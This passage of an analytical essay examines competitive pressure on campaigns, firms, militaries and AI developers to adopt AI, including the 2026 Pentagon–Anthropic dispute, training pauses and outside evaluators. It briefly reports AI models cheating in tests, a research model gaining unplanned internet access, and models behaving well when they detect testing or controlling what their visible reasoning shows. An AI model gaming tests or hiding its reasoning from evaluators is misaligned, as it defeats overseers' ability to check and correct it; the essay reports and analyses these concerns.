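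People in a laboratory version of such a race took a lot of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. The planned tests found no significant effect from raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent, or from people's general attitude to risk.

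Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The evidence that falling behind had the same effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the idea that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The paper argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race, increases the dangers for everyone and may bring smaller rewards than people expect. If that is right, a developer that understood its own interests would hold back, and it would give up less by stopping than it seems.

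### Could people lose influence without any AI seizing it?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society even if no AI tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human interests, and people would have less power to defend the votes and rights they still had.

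Competition drives the process, since a firm or country that kept people in roles AI could fill more cheaply would fall behind. Losses in one area also lead to losses in others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. This could happen even if the AI systems' aims were only slightly wrong, because each system could do roughly what its owner asked while the overall result moved away from what most people wanted.

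Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that people would drift into powerlessness if developers could make each AI faithfully serve its user at little extra cost. People could then ask their AI systems whether they were losing influence and how to stop it. This is a strong objection to the idea that the drift would go unnoticed. It is weaker where people notice but would lose out by acting alone, like the workers in Meng's model, or where they own too little for a faithful AI to do much for them.

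Critics can also point to people who do little paid work and still have influence. Pensioners do well in many democracies because they vote. The comparison is imperfect, because most workers expect to retire and so have a reason to protect pensions. Governments funded largely by oil are a closer comparison, since they depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many are undemocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can stay responsive to its citizens without depending heavily on their work.

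## Do AI developers, firms and armed forces face the same pressure?

Armed forces and AI developers probably face stronger pressure to adopt AI than election campaigns do, while most firms face less. A firm can do well even if a rival has better tools, but a country that loses a war may not get another chance. This table's entries are judgements about typical cases.

| | Campaigns | Firms | Armed forces | AI developers |
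|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the contest zero-sum? | Yes, for a single seat | Usually not | Largely, once fighting starts | Partly |
| Can they see whether AI works? | Seldom before the vote | Often, for routine work | Seldom before a war | Quickly for code, poorly for a model's aims |
| Who bears a failure? | The campaign and some voters | The firm and its customers | Soldiers and civilians | Possibly everyone |
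| Can they reverse adoption? | Yes, by the next election | Usually, if staff keep their skills | They can change supplier, but can't undo a strike | Less easily as AI does more of the work |
| Who can enforce a limit? | Broadcasters, platforms and courts | Regulators and courts | Only each side's own government | Governments, within their own countries |

Armed forces face the worst combination of conditions for adopting AI carefully, because the stakes are high, they can't fully test a weapon until a war begins, and no authority can punish both rivals. Even so, two countries at peace both want to avoid an accidental war, so their contest isn't purely zero-sum.

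Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that competing firms and competing AI developers are caught in the same trap. The trap has five conditions: there are many independent players, each player's choice harms the others, racing is each player's best option whatever the others do, everyone would be better off if all held back, and nobody can enforce restraint. If all five hold, it follows almost by definition that the players will race and end up worse off, so the main dispute is over whether racing is in fact the best option whatever the others do.

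Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows how fast armed rivals can escalate, but it is weak evidence that they ignore quality, because each side could see within days whether its drones were hitting targets.

### A bargaining game with an AI delegate

Firms trade as well as compete, and a trading partner's AI may help both sides. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was picked at random to make the trade.

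Every group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. All three used the same Google model, which is now old. Players could decline the help on any turn, and they could not see whether others were using it.

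Zhu and colleagues scored each player's gain as a share of the most the whole group could have gained.

| | Average gain |
|---|---|
| People in earlier games without AI | 0.179 |
| People who used the Delegate to make offers | 0.201 |
| People in the same games who never did | 0.218 |

In the two-campaign game, a campaign that refused the texting bot lost out when its rival bought one. But in the chip game, people who refused to delegate did at least as well when others could delegate, so they had no reason to fear being left behind. This is probably because both sides must agree to a trade. People tended to propose small, even swaps, while the AI proposed larger ones that created more value, and anyone who accepted a good offer shared in that value.

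The gap between 0.218 and 0.179 may not be an effect of delegation. Players chose whether to delegate, so those who refused may simply have been better bargainers. Games with the Advisor contained about as many successful AI offers as games with delegation, yet people who ignored the Advisor did no better than people in the earlier games. After Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, chance could also explain the gap. The 0.179 comes from a separate experiment, so players weren't randomly assigned between the two groups. The safer conclusion is that delegation did no visible harm to people who refused it.

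Players also disliked giving up control. When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44 per cent picked the Advisor and only 19 per cent the Delegate, although groups earned most with the Delegate. Most people therefore passed over a tool that seems to have helped them, which is the opposite of careless adoption. But players didn't know who else was using AI, so the experiment couldn't have started a bandwagon. It provides evidence about what players lose when a rival adopts AI, but little about the fear of looking behind the times.

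Some contests between organisations are closer to an election. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe several in Schneier on Security. Brazil's courts began using AI to sort cases, then received more and more cases that people had filed with AI's help. By one 2025 estimate, a fifth of public submissions to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau came from people using AI. An office that receives twice as many documents but has the same staff may have to use AI to read them, even if no one has shown that AI reads them well.

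### Is adoption slow where mistakes are costly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt AI slowly where errors are costly. Researchers can invent a method in months, but organisations need years to turn it into products, change how they work and satisfy regulators. One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

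That example only partly supports them. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the tool when the researchers published their results in 2021. It came with the hospitals' existing records software, so they could adopt it easily, much as small campaigns use their party's voter database.

Figures for the whole economy fit the argument better. Fortune reported in December 2026 that, in Census Bureau surveys, a quarter of US businesses used AI, compared with more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. In a Gallup survey that autumn, 16 per cent of US employees said they used AI daily at work. Software firms can test AI's work within minutes and fix most mistakes easily, so we would expect them to adopt it first. They know more about AI than other firms do, which could also explain the gap.

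Self-driving cars show that serious errors can hold back a careless firm. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept expanding. Competition rewarded the firm with the better safety record, but only because a regulator could take its rival's cars off the road.

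The US military is harder to fit into the argument, because it has adopted AI quickly for work in which mistakes could do serious harm. By February 2026 it was using Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that staff could not bring him a document unless they had run it through AI at least once. He wanted to force them to learn, so the rule applied whether or not AI improved the document.

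Military bureaucracy still slows adoption. Another official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, which didn't let staff build agents or connect AI to their email. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right that large organisations change slowly, but their argument is weaker where the people who choose the AI don't bear the consequences of its mistakes.

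### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the military be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gives a different reason for each exclusion.

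Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but he objected to them because current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the department on improving its reliability, and said the department had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, and better AI would only have strengthened that objection, because software that can assemble purchased location records and browsing histories into a picture of anyone's life is more dangerous the better it works.

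The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides how to fight. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. The department also made an argument about reliability. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a judge who took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. If reliability means doing what the user wants, a model that refuses a commander's order is unreliable to that commander, even when there is a good reason for the refusal.

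In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued, and said the label had cost it billions of dollars in business. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation. Her ruling left the military free to choose another supplier but not to punish the company for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

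### What rival suppliers agreed to

Elon Musk's xAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon before Anthropic refused, and Common Dreams cited a report that Google was close to signing one. OpenAI reached a deal within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) described the deal's conditions as "functionally identical" to the ones the Pentagon had just rejected.

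The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted a stronger limit that excluded fully autonomous weapons whatever the policy was. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on such weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban them outright.

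OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limits later. The published text dates the directive in a sentence about testing, but not in the clause about human control. OpenAI also relies on running its models only on its own cloud service, with its own filters and staff, and not on computers inside weapons. That would stop a drone from using the model after losing its connection, but would do less to stop a remote model from picking targets for a weapon that was still connected.

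OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance. An update on 2 March added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased personal data, the practice Amodei had singled out. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Competition between suppliers therefore didn't remove every limit, but it left the Pentagon free to reject the strictest one.

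By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Michael, who was defending his own department's decision, told Vincent that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Speed is easy for users to notice, but Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of the runs in Gray Swan's December tests. The military may use a different version of Grok, and for different tasks.

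Anthropic's refusal harmed the company considerably without visibly slowing the military's use of AI. We don't know whether it prevented any particular weapon. Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again depend on one model, a policy that would make the next refusal easier to ignore.

A presidential memorandum in June had already weakened suppliers' position. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. It also forbids suppliers to disable or alter a deployed model without approval, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports. But the memorandum still calls for reliable and controllable AI, and holds commanders personally accountable for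 preventing misuse such as unauthorised surveillance, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

Both AI companies gave competition between countries as a reason to supply the military at all. Amodei wrote of defeating "autocratic adversaries", and OpenAI wrote that potential adversaries were building AI into their own systems. This is clearer evidence of competitive pressure than most campaigns have provided, although both companies also stood to win contracts.

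### Can rival countries agree on limits?

After Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account used the phrase "always under human control". Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

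A person can be involved without deciding anything, like the people who pressed a button to send each campaign text. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each, so an army could meet a rule on human involvement and still leave the choice of targets to software.

Checking such a rule would also be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could let a drone that once waited for an operator's approval attack without it. Governments don't share a definition to check against, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

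The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance issued two months after Hegseth proposed the command, which is planned to start work by October 2027. The command could improve testing as well as speed up adoption, so its creation doesn't show that the Pentagon has stopped caring whether the weapons work.

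Most countries want international rules on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 of them voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But the decision on negotiations belonged to the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who work by consensus, so a few objectors can block what the rest want.

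Those countries met in Geneva in November, agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. They could not agree to negotiate a legally binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel had weakened the agreement, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (CNA, 2026). The countries whose weapons most worry the others are not the ones most willing to accept limits, much as the far-right AfD did not sign the German parties' pledge on deepfakes.

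### Developers that rely on their own models

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, in large part because it does the work well. Engineers can often test a program within minutes, and a company that went back to writing all its code by hand would fall behind.

The amount of code that AI writes doesn't show how much the companies have delegated. If an engineer reads and understands each change, AI has only drafted it. But if she can review 400 lines an hour and her AI agents write 10,000 lines a day, she would need 25 hours to read one day's output. She would have to check a sample, trust automated tests or let another AI review the code. An AI developer under pressure from rivals has a reason to accept these substitutes before anyone knows how much they miss.

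Research is riskier to delegate than ordinary coding, because a fault can carry over to later models. If a model with slightly wrong aims helps to write the safety tests for its successor, the tests may miss the same fault in it.

### The pauses of 2026

AI developers slowed down in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it now trains such models without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

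Anthropic acted without an incident prompting it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This wait directly limits delegation, since it gives people time to look for faults in a new model before it helps build the next one.

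Anthropic's six-week delay may do little to postpone the dangers. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of its length. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic in the meantime, and other developers can keep training. The forecast covers only timing, and the benefit could be much larger if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious security weakness.

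The commercial cost could also be larger than that, because Anthropic's next model might reach customers six weeks later. The company accepted this cost voluntarily, which counts against the idea that rivals can never hold back. But a six-week delay is weak evidence when a company expects to stay near the front. The evidence would be stronger if a developer waited until it had fixed a fault, however long that took, while a rival moved ahead.

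### What can outside evaluators check?

Evaluators inside the companies could help developers trust one another's promises. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, the nonprofit that ran the programming experiment, access much like an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope.

With this kind of access, evaluators should be able to compare what a company announces with what its staff do. They could check whether a training run has stopped, whether staff ran a safety test as described, and whether managers ignored a warning. An outside tester who receives only the finished model can't check any of this.

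Evaluators can't verify that a model's aims are right. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and reading its reasoning is becoming a less dependable check. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. An evaluator could honestly report that a company had followed every procedure and still miss a serious fault in its model.

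The companies also keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Neither company has announced that evaluators can stop a release. METR's presence at both companies might still help with mutual distrust. If the two agreed to pause together, METR would be well placed to confirm that both had stopped, provided the agreements let it inspect the relevant systems and publish its findings. It could not confirm a pause by a developer that had not given it access.

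### Should people hand decisions to superintelligent AI?

Leading developers disagreed publicly in November 2026 about how far delegation should go. Axios' *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

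Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

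Amodei's distinction allows a great deal of delegation. A self-driving car, for example, makes life-and-death decisions that nobody approves individually. Wang and Altman would probably accept such delegation too, since their companies build agents that act without approval at every step. The public statements therefore show less disagreement about delegating tasks than the headline suggests.

The harder cases lie between driving a car and governing a country. Suppose a government lets AI decide each application for disability benefits. Each decision is a task, but together they determine how the country treats disabled people, so the government could end up delegating the policy without ever voting to do so. All three men also lead organisations that compete for customers and political goodwill, so each had a commercial reason to make his own sound like the safer choice. None of their statements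 commits a company to stop at a particular point if its rivals go further.

### Which restraints carry over from campaigns?

Campaigns held back from using AI-made advertisements mainly where their own supporters disliked them. Public opinion could restrain military AI in the same way, but it is divided by party. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 47 per cent of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31 per cent with Hegseth. Republicans backed Hegseth by 62 per cent to 14, so the Trump administration risked little with its own supporters. Democrats backed Anthropic by 78 per cent to 4, which may matter more once their party controls Congress.

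One supplier's refusal does not stop the Pentagon, just as it did not stop Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s campaign, whose chatbot returned using another provider's model. Refusal would work only if every capable supplier refused, and the June memorandum gives each of them more to lose by refusing.

The most promising counterpart to campaign laws is in AI development. The campaign laws that changed behaviour most gave regulators few companies to police. Similarly, only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they use chips from a few manufacturers. Governments can also intervene quickly. Constantin reports that the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and that developers in India lost access to them overnight. But such an order leaves the company's Chinese rivals free to continue, whereas Britain's television ban binds every party in an election.

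A cap on the computing power that developers use for training might work like a campaign spending limit, because a developer at the cap would have to choose its experiments more carefully. The United States and China have not agreed to such a cap.

Customers can often claim damages from a firm when its product hurts them, much as people can sue over robocalls. Armed forces have much more legal protection. American law excludes most claims for damage that the military causes in combat, and Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

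Firms and developers can test most routine uses of AI beforehand, about as cheaply as a campaign can test an advertisement. Armed forces can test AI in exercises, but an exercise can't fully reproduce an enemy who is trying to deceive the software.
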